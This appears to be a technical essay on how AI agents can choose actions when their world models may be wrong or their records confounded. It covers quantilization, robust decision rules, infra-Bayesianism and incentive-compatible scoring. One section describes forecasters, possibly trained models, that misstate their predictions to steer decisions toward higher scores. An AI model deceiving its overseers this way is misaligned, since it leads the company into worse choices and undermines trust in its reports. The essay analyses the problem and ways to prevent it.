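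The penalty works only if the models disagree where they are wrong, but models trained on the same records can share a mistake. If no record mentions a legal hold, all five models will predict that compressing a directory under a hold is fine, and the penalty will be close to zero. In the door task, Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five models, which raised success from 39% to 61%. Correcting the data instead raised it to 82%. The models had probably all learned the wrong positions, though Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

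A different penalty did better. The planner has both the actions and the states the model predicts for them, so it can check whether they match. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the total movement between two successive predicted states, then had the planner penalize plans whose actions did not add up to that movement. Success rose to 76%, with no corrected data and almost no extra computing time. But the check did not significantly improve the six combinations that already worked well, and in one of them success fell from 67% to 52%. It also can't detect a missing court order, because the predicted states would still match the actions.

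*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that is pessimistic even where its experience gives no warning. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of −*L* is possible, where *L* is large. Once it regularly earns high rewards, trying something new risks a large loss for a small gain. With *L* = 1,000, an agent that earns 0.9 will reject a new scheme that promises 1.0 if it thinks the chance of getting −1,000 is more than about one in 10,000. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a fixed threshold.

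Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this idealized agent eventually does about as well per step as its best mentor. They also prove that if a sufficiently simple rule can recognize some kind of event, the agent won't cause such an event unless a mentor already has. The protection therefore depends on the mentors never causing a disaster themselves.

All these forms of pessimism reject some good actions. Moving the directory to cheaper storage might be worth 9, but if the records contain few such moves, the models' predictions will disagree and the agent will compress the directory instead. It then gathers no evidence about cheaper storage, so the disagreement never shrinks. Some older methods, such as R-Max, treat uncertain actions as promising, so that the agent tries them and learns. That makes sense when a mistake would do little harm. For example, an agent could test cheaper storage on a copy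 of the directory, but it shouldn't delete the only copy to learn what deletion does.

### Choosing at random from the good actions

Unlike the corrections so far, which change the scores, quantilization changes how the agent uses them. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced it in a 2016 workshop paper. The agent starts with a trusted base distribution, such as how often careful administrators take each action. It sorts these actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction *q*. If *B(a)* is the frequency of action *a* in the base distribution, an action within the top fraction has probability *B(a)*/*q*, and an action outside it has probability zero.

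No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. If each action has some hidden cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost for the agent ≤ (1/q) · expected cost for the base distribution

MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) gives examples in which an agent that draws from the top 10% of actions does at most 10 times the base level of damage on average, and one that draws from the top 1% does at most 100 times. Suppose administrators type a faulty command once in 10,000 jobs, it does 200 units of damage, and the model wrongly ranks it first. An agent that always takes the top-ranked action will run the command every time it is among the candidates. An agent that draws from the top 10% will run it once in 1,000 jobs, which averages 0.2 units of damage per job, 10 times the administrators' 0.02.

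Quantilization also stops the optimizer's curse from growing as the agent considers more scripts. If every script is equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, an agent that draws from the top 10% overestimates its choice by about 1.75, whether it considers a hundred scripts or a million.

The guarantee holds even if no one knows which actions have hidden harms, provided those actions are rare in the base distribution. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that people may forget to mention some failures when they specify a goal, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This argument is less convincing for a base distribution learned from the whole internet than for one learned from a company's best administrators. MIRI adds that quantilization works poorly when ordinary actions in the base distribution tend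 to have very high or very low expected utility.

The agent also loses much of the benefit of good but unusual actions. Suppose administrators move a directory to cheaper storage in 2% of jobs, which has a value of 9, and compress it in most of the others, which has a value of 6.4. An agent that draws from the top 10% of actions moves the directory 20% of the time and averages 6.9. If it drew from the top 2%, it would move the directory every time, but the limit on hidden harm would rise to 50 times the base level. If no administrator has ever used cheaper storage, the agent never will, whatever percentage it draws from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that the method will lose too much performance to be worthwhile, because it restricts planning everywhere instead of only where there is risk.

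A milder restriction is to let one program propose plans and use the world model mainly to judge them. *CriticJEPA* (2026) does this, allowing only short corrections to the proposed plans, and reports better control with the same world model. But this arrangement doesn't limit hidden harm the way quantilization does, because the agent can still take the top-ranked proposal every time.

Long tasks weaken the limit as well. If a disaster requires five particular commands in a row, and the agent draws each from the top 10%, the sequence can become 100,000 times as likely as it was for the administrators. Drawing once from the top 10% of whole policies would keep the factor at 10, but the agent would need a way to rank whole policies. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for a version of this problem with finitely many states and actions. The algorithm assumes that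 the harms of separate decisions are independent, which doesn't hold for a disaster that takes five steps to cause.

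## Choosing when no available model is true

An agent can usually improve its estimates by keeping records, but this only works reliably if one of the models it compares is true. Often none is, which statisticians call misspecification. More records can then make the agent very confident in a model that leads it to the wrong action.

### What learning does when every model is wrong

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and an agent has only two models of it. One gives heads a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.8. Neither is true, but 0.3 is closer by the measure that matters for learning, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and a model M, it is

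D(P ‖ M) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / M(x) )

where the sum runs over everything that could happen. The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right, and it grows as the model gives less probability to things that do happen. For the first model it is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.7) = 0.087, and for the second it is 0.223.

Each toss moves the logarithm of the odds toward the first model by the difference, 0.136, on average. After 100 tosses the expected shift is 13.6, so an agent that started with even odds favors 0.3 by e^13.6, or about 800,000 to 1. The agent is practically certain of a model that is wrong by 20 percentage points. Bayes' rule can't reveal the error because it only compares the models on the list.

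Luck can also make the agent just as certain of the worse model. If 60 of the 100 tosses come up heads, the odds favor the 0.8 model by about 6,000 to 1. The worse model is ahead after 100 tosses in about one run in ten, but almost never after 1,000 tosses.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that belief ends up confined to a certain set of models under fairly general conditions. Kleijn (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, written with van der Vaart, shows that belief concentrates near the models with the smallest divergence from the truth, even in very flexible families of models. (Such results need some technical conditions, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where the usual one isn't enough.)

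Berk's set can contain several models that are equally close to the truth, and the agent's beliefs need not settle on any of them. For example, a coin may be fair while the agent's only two models put the probability of heads at 0.3 and 0.7. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.7 model by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. A lead of ten heads or ten tails is common after 100 tosses, so the agent will often favor one model by thousands to one and later favor the other just as strongly.

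### Why the closest model can give the wrong action

In the original disk-space table, the agent should delete a directory if the probability that billing needs it is below 3.1%, and compress it if the probability is between 3.1% and 25%. Suppose the true probability is 5%, and the agent has two models, one with a probability of 2% and the other with 12%. The 2% model has the smaller divergence, and a typical log of 1,000 directories is about 300,000 times as probable under it as under the 12% model. The agent therefore uses the 2% model, deletes the directory and loses 1.9 units on average. The 12% model would have led it to compress, which is the right choice at 5%.

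An agent with only two models could avoid this by counting how many directories billing needed. The problem is harder to avoid with a world model that predicts many things at once, because the divergence includes all of them. Suppose one model correctly puts the billing risk at 5%, and another puts it at 1%. This error raises the second model's divergence by 0.041 per job. If the second model also gives the actual size of the compressed file 1.05 times the probability that the first model does, its divergence falls by 0.049 per job. It then has the lower divergence overall, although the file size has no effect on the choice.

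*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) quotes the statistician George Box's warning against worrying about mice when there are tigers about. Here the billing risk is the tiger, and it matters much more than the file size. An engineer can score models on just the predictions that affect the choice, but she has to know beforehand which ones those are.

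An agent's actions can also change which wrong model looks closest. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study learners whose actions affect the data they learn from, and note that the learner's actions sometimes never settle. Suppose owners tidy up their directories while the agent keeps asking about them, and stop tidying once it starts deleting. If all the agent's models assume that a fixed share of directories is needed, the agent will start deleting when it sees that share fall, then go back to asking when it sees the share rise.

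### Judging actions by the worst model

One response is to stop looking for a single best model. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a person should keep a set *Q* of models and judge each action by the one under which it does worst:

V(a) = min over q in Q of EU_q(a)

She then takes the action with the highest V. This rule is called maxmin expected utility.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses a choice between two urns as an illustration. The first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a $100 bet on the second urn, whichever color they bet on. No single probability of drawing red can explain this, because the values of the red and black bets would then add up to $100 for either urn. Valuing each bet by its lowest expected payoff across a set of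 models does explain it. Someone whose models put the chance of red in the second urn anywhere from 40% to 60% will value either bet there at $40, because each color has at least a 40% chance in every model.

In the disk-space example, suppose the chance that billing needs the data ranges from 2% to 10% across the agent's models. Deleting and compressing both do worst at 10%, where deleting is worth −1 and compressing is worth 5.8. Asking is worth 4 under every model, so compressing has the best worst case and the agent chooses it.

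The main criticism of maxmin is that the choice depends entirely on the most extreme model in the set. The agent compresses if the highest figure is below 25% and otherwise asks. If its only evidence is a log in which one directory out of twenty was in use, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to 24.9%, and a 99% interval extends to 32%. The agent compresses with the first interval and asks with the second, and maxmin provides no basis for choosing between them. A single far-fetched model can also make the agent reject an action that does very well under all the others.

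### Charging for distance from a model

Maxmin takes every model in the set equally seriously and treats everything outside it as impossible. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a more gradual limit. They start with one reference model *q* and let the worst case differ from it at a price:

V(a) = min over p of [ EU_p(a) + λ · D(p ‖ q) ]

Here *p* can be any set of probabilities, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and λ (lambda) is the price per unit of divergence. A low λ makes large departures cheap, so it suits someone who distrusts the model. The minimum works out to −λ · ln Σ q(s) · e^(−u(a, s)/λ), where *u* is the utility of the action in state *s*. With a reference probability of 5% that billing needs the directory, the values are:

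| λ | Delete | Compress | Ask the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No departures allowed | 4.5 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| 20 | −41.6 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | −91.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The agent compresses until λ falls below about 3.7, and then asks.

λ is hard to choose because its meaning depends on the units of utility, but we can check the probabilities it implies. With λ = 100, the worst case for deleting is that billing needs 14% of the directories, which a log of one in twenty can't rule out. With λ = 20, the worst case is 93%, which the log clearly rules out. For compressing, where less is at stake, the worst case with λ = 20 is only 9%. The rule therefore judges each action by a different set of probabilities, and a value of λ that is reasonable for one action can be absurd for another.

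The rule also can't make up for possibilities that the reference model leaves out. The divergence is infinite if *p* gives any probability to something to which *q* gives zero probability. If the reference model includes neither a legal hold nor a catch-all, an agent will therefore never give a hold any probability, however low its λ.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues combine this rule with maxmin. Their decision-maker has a set *Q* of what they call structured models, which she has some scientific or practical reason to use, but she suspects that none of them is true. She therefore also considers unstructured models, which may have no rationale of their own, and charges each for its distance from the nearest structured one:

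V(a) = min over p of [ EU_p(a) + λ · min over q in Q of D(p ‖ q) ]

This rule reduces to Hansen and Sargent's when there is a single structured model, and to maxmin when λ is infinite. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues describe maxmin as neutral toward misspecification, because the chooser acts as if one of her models were true. If the structured models run from 2% to 10% and λ is 100, deleting is worth −8.3, compressing 5.7 and asking 4, so the agent still compresses. It switches to asking when λ falls below about 5.9.

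The rule can be derived from two rankings of actions. The first puts one action above another only if it does at least as well under every structured model, after applying the penalty for departures from that model. This leaves many pairs unranked. The second ranks every pair, and decides cautiously between actions that the first leaves unranked. The derivation shows that the rule is a consistent way to be cautious, but it doesn't determine how cautious to be. The user has to choose both the set of structured models and the size of the penalty, and the caution from these two choices adds up.

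### Describing only part of the environment

Guarantees for learning agents usually assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses the learner considers. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that this assumption is often unrealistic in the physical world. The world is computationally far more complex than the agent, so a family of models that included an exact description of it would be intractably large.

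Other learners make it even harder to satisfy the assumption that one of the available models is true. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. If Alice learns to play a strategy outside the class, Bob's assumption about her is false.

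Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that weakens realizability. Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced it in a series of posts, which Kosoy discussed in an interview with Filan (2021). Each hypothesis describes only part of the environment. It assigns every action a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and the distribution that applies may change each time, for any reason. The learner needs one of these partial descriptions to be true, but doesn't have to model the rest of the environment.

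Kosoy's example is a program that sets the traffic lights in a small city. The residents make a fixed number of leisure trips on average, but nobody can predict how they divide them between the beach and the cinema. The program learns the total and treats the split as arbitrary. It then looks for the timings that give the best guaranteed result, whatever the split.

The theory measures performance by regret, the shortfall from what someone who knew the true hypothesis could have guaranteed:

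regret = T · V* − expected total reward

Here *T* is the number of rounds and *V\** is the best guaranteed reward per round. This standard is lower than usual because it compares the traffic program with the best timings for the worst possible split, rather than the split that actually happened. Kosoy describes the lower standard as the drawback of making a weaker assumption.

Learning with sets of distributions also requires a new way to update. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A ball is drawn, and a woman will win $90 if it is yellow or if it matches the color she chooses, red or black. Choosing black guarantees an average of $60, while choosing red guarantees only $30, since there may be no yellow balls, so she plans to choose black. Before she chooses, she hears that the ball isn't yellow. She applies Bayes' rule to each possible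 mixture separately and finds that the chance of black could be as low as zero, while the chance of red is at least 1/3. By the maxmin rule she now switches to red, against her plan.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping the value of the possibilities that the news ruled out. For each mixture, it adds what she would have won on average from yellow balls. With *b* black balls, choosing black has a total value of *b* + (60 − *b*) = 60, and choosing red has a total value of 30 + (60 − *b*), which could be as low as 30, so she still chooses black.

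### What has been proved, and what is missing

Most of the proofs concern bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees the outcome, with nothing carried over to the next round. In a robust linear bandit, each hypothesis restricts the possible outcomes of an action through a set of linear equations. The main results so far are upper bounds on regret, leaving out logarithmic factors:

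| Source | Problem | Growth of regret | Fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, 2024 | Robust linear bandits | √T, times the square of the number of unknowns | Not shown |
| Appel and Kosoy, 2025 | Robust linear bandits | √T, times the number of unknowns | Not shown |
| Appel and Kosoy, 2025 | Repeated tasks with finitely many states and actions | √T | Not shown |
| Kosoy and Pathak, 2026 | Robust linear bandits with ball-shaped sets of actions and outcomes | √T | Yes |

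With regret that grows like √T, the average shortfall per round falls to a tenth when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. For prediction without actions, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) shows that the lowest possible number of mistakes over *N* rounds is roughly constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to *N*, depending on the class of hypotheses.

The simpler of Kosoy and Pathak's two algorithms keeps a guess about which average outcomes are possible for each action. It picks the action whose worst outcome within that guess is best, repeats it for a while, and widens the guess if the average outcome falls outside it. The guess widens only a few times, because each widening adds a lot to it. The algorithm is therefore pessimistic about the outcomes within its guess but optimistic about what it hasn't yet observed.

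As with R-Max, that optimism is acceptable only where mistakes do little harm, and in a bandit a bad choice affects only one round. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments in which the first move leads permanently to either heaven or hell. The move that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so no learner can have low regret in both. The theory can't provide a guarantee if the agent has to learn about irreversible actions by trying them.

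Small changes to the problem also make it much harder to compute. If the possible outcomes form a simplex (the shape one gets by listing finitely many outcomes and tracking their probabilities) instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm. The ball-shaped set of actions matters here, because an older algorithm is fast enough for a short list of separate actions.

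Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. In one test, it repeatedly chose between two levers that gave a reward of 1 unit with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 lever also had a small chance of losing 1,000 units. The agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, and judged each lever by the worse case.

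When 99% of the worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian agent given the correct percentage. A Bayesian agent given a figure of 1% had a median regret of 609.6. When only 1% of the worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent given the correct percentage, because the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding a lever that was almost always safe.

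The comparison makes the Bayesian approach look worse than it is. The reported regrets imply that the trap went off on about 1% of pulls, for an average loss of 10 units per pull. A Bayesian agent that assigned risky worlds a probability above about 4% would therefore also have avoided the higher-reward lever. The infra-Bayesian agent did better because it didn't need that estimate, but its designers still had to specify that the trap might exist. Aryal and colleagues also say that the agent works only for problems with few hypotheses and no lasting states, and that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

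### Looking for the conditions that break a plan

Planners of water supplies and climate policy have long had to act without a model they trust. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research institute RAND developed a method for them called robust decision making. Its users start with a plan instead of a forecast, simulate it under many combinations of assumptions, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plan to deal with those conditions and run the simulations again.

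Suppose the plan for the server is to compress every old directory. The team doesn't know how often billing needs one or how large the loss from a delayed billing run would be, so it tries probabilities from 0 to 20% and losses from 0 to 50, spread evenly. The plan does worse than asking the owner in 44% of these combinations.

The next step is to find a simple description of the failures. "Probability above 10% and loss above 20" covers 68% of them, and nearly every case that fits it is a failure. "Probability above 8% and loss above 15" covers 87%, but about one in eleven of the cases that fit it is a success. Analysts usually have to trade coverage, the share of failures that fit the description, against density, the share of fitting cases that are failures.

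If the team can tell beforehand which delays would cause large losses, it can have the agent ask about any directory where the loss would exceed 20. The new plan does worse than always asking in only 6% of cases, but in 22% of cases the agent now asks when compressing would have been better.

*Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, a chapter from RAND, describes how the method helped seven US states plan for the Colorado River. RAND joined the planning study in January 2012. It identified the conditions in which the basin would fail to deliver the required water, built a tool for combining possible remedies into portfolios, and tested the portfolios across thousands of simulated futures. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) traces the federal Bureau of Reclamation's interest in such methods to this study, and cites the unexpected severity and length of the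 basin's drought as an example of the uncertainty involved. The study shows that many parties who disagree about the future can use the method together, but it can't show whether they chose better than they would have with an ordinary forecast.

The method still requires some judgment about probabilities. The 44% is a share of simulated cases and depends on the ranges the team picked, so somebody has to judge whether the failures are likely enough to justify a revision. All the simulations also use the same basic model, so they can't reveal a danger it leaves out, such as a court order.

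### How wrong can the estimate be?

In info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, a decision-maker starts with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result. For each action, they calculate how far off the estimate can be before the result might fall below that minimum, then choose the action that tolerates the largest error.

Suppose the agent estimates that billing needs 5% of old directories, and the company wants an average value of at least 5. Compressing meets this requirement as long as the true figure is at most 16.7%, so it tolerates an error of 11.7 percentage points. Deleting falls short even if the estimate is right, and asking falls short whatever the true figure is, so the agent compresses. The method's main advantage is that no one has to estimate how probable any error is.

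The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory tests an action only near the estimate, which may be a poor guess if the uncertainty is severe. Suppose the agent could also send billing a copy of the directory, which is worth 4.8 if nobody needs the files and 9 if billing does. Copying meets the requirement whenever the true chance that billing needs the files is above 4.8%. Since the estimate is 5%, it can be too high by only about 0.2 points before copying falls short, so info-gap theory ranks compressing higher. But copying meets the requirement over 95% of the range from 0 to 100%, and compressing over only 17% of it.

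The theory's preference makes sense if the company has good reason to think the true figure is near 5%, because then most of that range doesn't matter. But if 5% is just the first number someone wrote down, the 11.7 points are very little evidence about whether compressing is safe.

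## Learning what an action causes from records of other actions

An estimate such as the 5% chance that billing needs a directory usually comes from records of earlier jobs. The reasons people had for choosing their actions in those jobs are often connected with the results. Accurate records can therefore lead to a badly wrong forecast for an agent that chooses differently.

### The engineers who checked first

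Suppose a server holds 100 old directories, and 20 of them are still in use. Engineers check each directory before deciding whether to delete it. They delete 77, one of which is in use, so their log records harm in 1.3% of deletions. An agent that deletes directories without checking them will cause harm in 20% of deletions.

The 1.3% is a conditional probability, the share of harmful cases among the deletions that happened. The 20% is an interventional probability, the share of harmful cases if somebody sets the action from outside, whatever the directory is like. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for an action set in this way:

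P(harm | deleted) = 1/77 = 0.013

P(harm | do(delete)) = 20/100 = 0.20

The figures differ because whether a directory is in use affects both the engineers' choice and the result of deleting it. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. With the utilities from the original disk-space table, an agent that relies on the 1.3% expects deleting to be worth 8.6, but it is worth −12, while compressing is worth 4.6. A log of a million directories would give the same 1.3%. The figure is right, however, for an agent that runs the same check before deleting.

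### When records are enough

Suppose the log also includes the result of each check. The engineers' check cleared 77 directories and flagged the other 23 as possibly in use, and they deleted only the cleared ones. If *z* is the result of the check, one can try to calculate the interventional probability by taking the harm rate for each result and weighting it by how common that result is:

P(harm | do(delete)) = Σ P(harm | deleted, z) · P(z)

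The cleared directories contribute 1/77 × 0.77, or 1%. The engineers never deleted a flagged directory, so the log doesn't reveal how often that would do harm. The total could be anything from 1% to 24%. (It is 20% because 19 of the 23 flagged directories are in use.)

Records are enough to learn what an action causes if they include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, and if somebody has tried the action in similar situations. As Madapathi (2026) points out in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, an ordinary predictive model can then learn the correct interventional probabilities from enough data, without a special causal method.

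Confirming the first condition requires knowing how the engineers made their decisions, because a log that omits the check looks the same as a complete one. This is easier with an AI agent's own log, if the company stores everything the agent saw before it acted. Choosing actions at random also satisfies the condition, which is why medical researchers randomize their trials, but an agent that deleted directories at random would do harm one time in five.

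The second condition is harder to meet for an agent that learns from its own experience. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues note in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) that the agent's current policy determines which states and outcomes it encounters, so a failure to explore limits what it can learn later.

### Reweighting old results

Importance weighting is a standard way to estimate how a new policy would have done, using only the results of an old one. This task is called off-policy evaluation. Each old result counts more if the new policy is more likely than the old one to take that action, and less if it is less likely:

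estimate = (1/n) · Σ [ π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] · rᵢ

Here *n* is the number of cases, *xᵢ* is the situation in case *i*, *aᵢ* is the action taken and *rᵢ* is the result. The π (pi) terms are the probabilities that the new and old policies choose that action in that situation.

Suppose the log covers 10,000 directories, with 7,700 cleared and 2,300 flagged. The engineers delete every cleared directory, and 100 of those deletions cause harm. They also delete a random 1% of the flagged directories, and 19 of those 23 deletions cause harm. The harm rate among these deletions is only 1.5%. To evaluate an agent that deletes everything, we give each cleared deletion a weight of 1/1 and each flagged deletion a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. The estimated harm rate is then (100 × 1 + 19 × 100)/10,000, or 20%, which matches the true rate.

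However, nearly all of this estimate comes from 19 cases, each of which adds one percentage point. With slightly different luck, the log might have contained 15 or 23 such cases, and the estimate would have been 16% or 24%. A log of only 100 directories would have a 79% chance of containing no flagged deletions.

If the engineers never delete flagged directories, the formula fails. The weight for such a deletion would require dividing by zero, but the log contains no such deletion, so a program never attempts the division and simply adds up the cleared cases, reporting a harm rate of 1%. An evaluator therefore has to check for situations where the new policy might take an action the old one never took, and refuse to give an estimate that depends on them.

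Longer tasks make such gaps more common, because the weight for a whole task is the product of the weights for its steps. Suppose an agent always issues the same ten commands, and the engineers would have chosen each one half the time. Only about one job in 1,024 matches the agent's whole sequence, and that job gets a weight of 1,024.

### Models built from separate causes

If nobody has tried an action in a given situation, a model can forecast its effect only by extrapolating from other actions. A causal model does this by learning a separate mechanism for each variable, and each mechanism depends on only a few other variables. An action replaces the mechanism of the variable it sets and leaves the rest unchanged. A model that has learned how a missing file affects the billing run, and how a full disk affects it, may then be able to forecast their combined effect, even if the records contain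 no case where both occurred.

Madapathi tested this idea in seven simulated systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each variable's next value depended on the current values of some of the others, plus noise. The models learned from a log of 10,000 steps. In about half of those steps, the program set one randomly chosen variable to a random value. Because these actions were random, the log had no confounding. The experiment therefore tests whether causal structure helps a model extrapolate, but doesn't show that it can correct a misleading log like the engineers'.

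A planner then used each of four models, the causal model and three world models without causal structure, to choose among six actions. It forecast three steps ahead, rejected any action predicted to push a designated safety variable past its limit, and took no action if it had rejected all six. In the scores below, 0 is the rate of safety violations for a planner given the system's true mechanisms, and 1 is the rate for a planner that predicts actions will change nothing.

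| Test | Causal model | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, actions that set one | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, actions that set two | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, actions that set one | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 20 variables, actions that set two | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The gap between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, since the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. The evidence that it is safer is stronger for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. For these actions, the causal model was safer than each rival in at least 13 of 15 runs in the 10-variable systems. The results for 20 variables come from only two systems.

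Madapathi also helped the best competing models by having the planner overwrite the variables that an action sets, so the models didn't have to learn the action's direct effects. Without this help, the best competing model's score for single actions in the 20-variable systems worsened from 0.53 to 0.72. Anyone who knows which variables an action sets can therefore get much of the benefit of a causal model without using one.

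The causal model lost its advantage when it had to learn its own variables from the observations. Its scores for single actions, where lower is better, rose to 0.68 with 10 variables and 0.90 with 20, worse than all its rivals. When instructed to set the third observed variable, the model set its third learned variable, but nothing in training made the two correspond. This matters for real agents because camera images and terminal output don't come divided into the right variables.

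The systems were also synthetic and had the same form as the causal model, which Madapathi calls the most favorable setting for that model. The tests included no language models. Madapathi has withdrawn a claim in an earlier version of the paper of a 36-fold reduction in safety violations compared with a transformer. The earlier model had learned that no variable affected any other, and the transformer did badly mainly because the test used action values outside its training range.

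### Forecasts that nobody can check

The log has no results for actions that nobody took, which also makes it hard to judge a forecaster. If an agent forecasts the results of deleting, compressing and asking, and the company compresses, nobody finds out whether the other two forecasts were right. A forecaster optimized for a high score can use these unchecked forecasts to steer the decision.

Ordinarily, a proper scoring rule can reward honesty, because a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting what it believes. The logarithmic rule, for example, gives a score of ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. But the rule also gives higher scores for events that are easy to predict.

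Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats an example from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which we can fill in with two plans for moving a database. Plan A has a 50% chance of finishing on time and plan B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the company chooses A, and the expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance, the company chooses B, and the expected score is

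0.25 · ln 0.25 + 0.75 · ln 0.75 = −0.56

The forecaster therefore benefits from lying, and nobody discovers the lie because the company never tries plan A. Othman and Sandholm proved that a company with a single forecaster can't avoid this problem if it always takes the action with the best forecast and uses a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike.

A model trained only to predict old records gets no reward for steering outcomes, since its forecasts can't change what has already happened. Hudson suggests that steering could still arise, for example if a model searches for the forecast with the highest expected score, or if developers keep the models that score best after deployment.

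### Paying for forecasts of decisions

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts bet on the result of each possible action. The decision-maker chooses an action based on the prices and cancels all bets on the other actions. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who wants to hire one of two developers, A and B. The market prices imply a 60% chance that A would finish a project on time and an 80% chance that B would. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. She can earn money only by correcting A's price, and only if the manager hires A. She therefore raises A's price to 70% and pushes B's below that. The manager hires A, the worse developer, and cancels the bets on B, so the expert loses no money by misstating B's chances.

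Chen and colleagues solve this by having the manager choose at random, with known probabilities, and dividing each score by the probability of the action taken:

score = s / P(action taken)

Here *s* is the score under an ordinary proper scoring rule. If the manager hires A with probability 0.05, the forecast for A is scored one time in twenty, but its score is then multiplied by twenty. This is importance weighting again, applied to scores. It makes the expert's expected score the same as if the manager had tested every forecast, so she gains nothing by steering the decision.

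It also requires every action to have some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues prove that otherwise no scheme can strictly reward honesty about all the actions. A company that wanted honest forecasts about deleting a directory would have to delete one occasionally. The company can make deletions rare, but the maximum it might have to pay the experts grows without limit as the probability of deletion approaches zero.

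The company can avoid random choices by asking for less. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends one action and forecasts its result, after which the company always follows the recommendation. One rule that works when expected utilities are positive is

score = m · u − m²/2

where *m* is the expert's forecast of the utility and *u* is the utility the company gets. If the true expected utility is *E*, the expected score is highest when *m* = *E*, and it then equals *E*²/2. In the original disk-space table, recommending compression earns 20.5 on average and recommending deletion earns 10.1, so the expert does best by naming the better action and giving its true value.

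One can think of *m* as a number of shares in the company's project, each paying *u*. The price rises with each share, so the expert buys until the next one costs what it is worth. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some edge cases, every scheme that rewards honest recommendations amounts to giving or selling the expert such shares. None of these schemes can strictly reward accuracy about anything except the expected utility. From these incentives alone, the company can learn that compressing is worth 6.4 but not how likely it is to disrupt billing. If there are several experts, the scheme must not let any of them profit when the project goes badly, which rules out the short-selling common in ordinary markets.

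This approach requires the company to measure its utility. Hudson objects that utilities are often hard to specify. For example, if the company measures only disk space and billing delays, an expert with shares gains nothing by mentioning a court order. Hudson also objects that an outcome might change what the decision-maker wants or whether she can report it honestly.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

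A forecast can affect the result even if nobody uses it to choose between listed actions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call forecasts performative when they influence the outcome they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an election forecast that changes how people vote.

Suppose an agent publishes a forecast *f* of the share of old directories that people still need. A high forecast alarms the owners, who move their files elsewhere, so the true share is 0.20 − 0.5*f*. If the agent forecasts 20%, the true share is 10%. It retrains and forecasts 10%, but the share is then 15%. When it retrains again and forecasts 15%, the share is 12.5%. The forecasts approach 13.3%, which is still correct after the owners react to it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable and give conditions under which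 retraining leads to one.

Retraining works here because the owners' reaction is only half as large as the change in the forecast. If the true share were 0.30 − 1.5*f*, a forecast of 12% would be stable, but an agent that started with a forecast of 10% would next forecast 15%, then 7.5%, then 18.75%, moving further from 12% each time.

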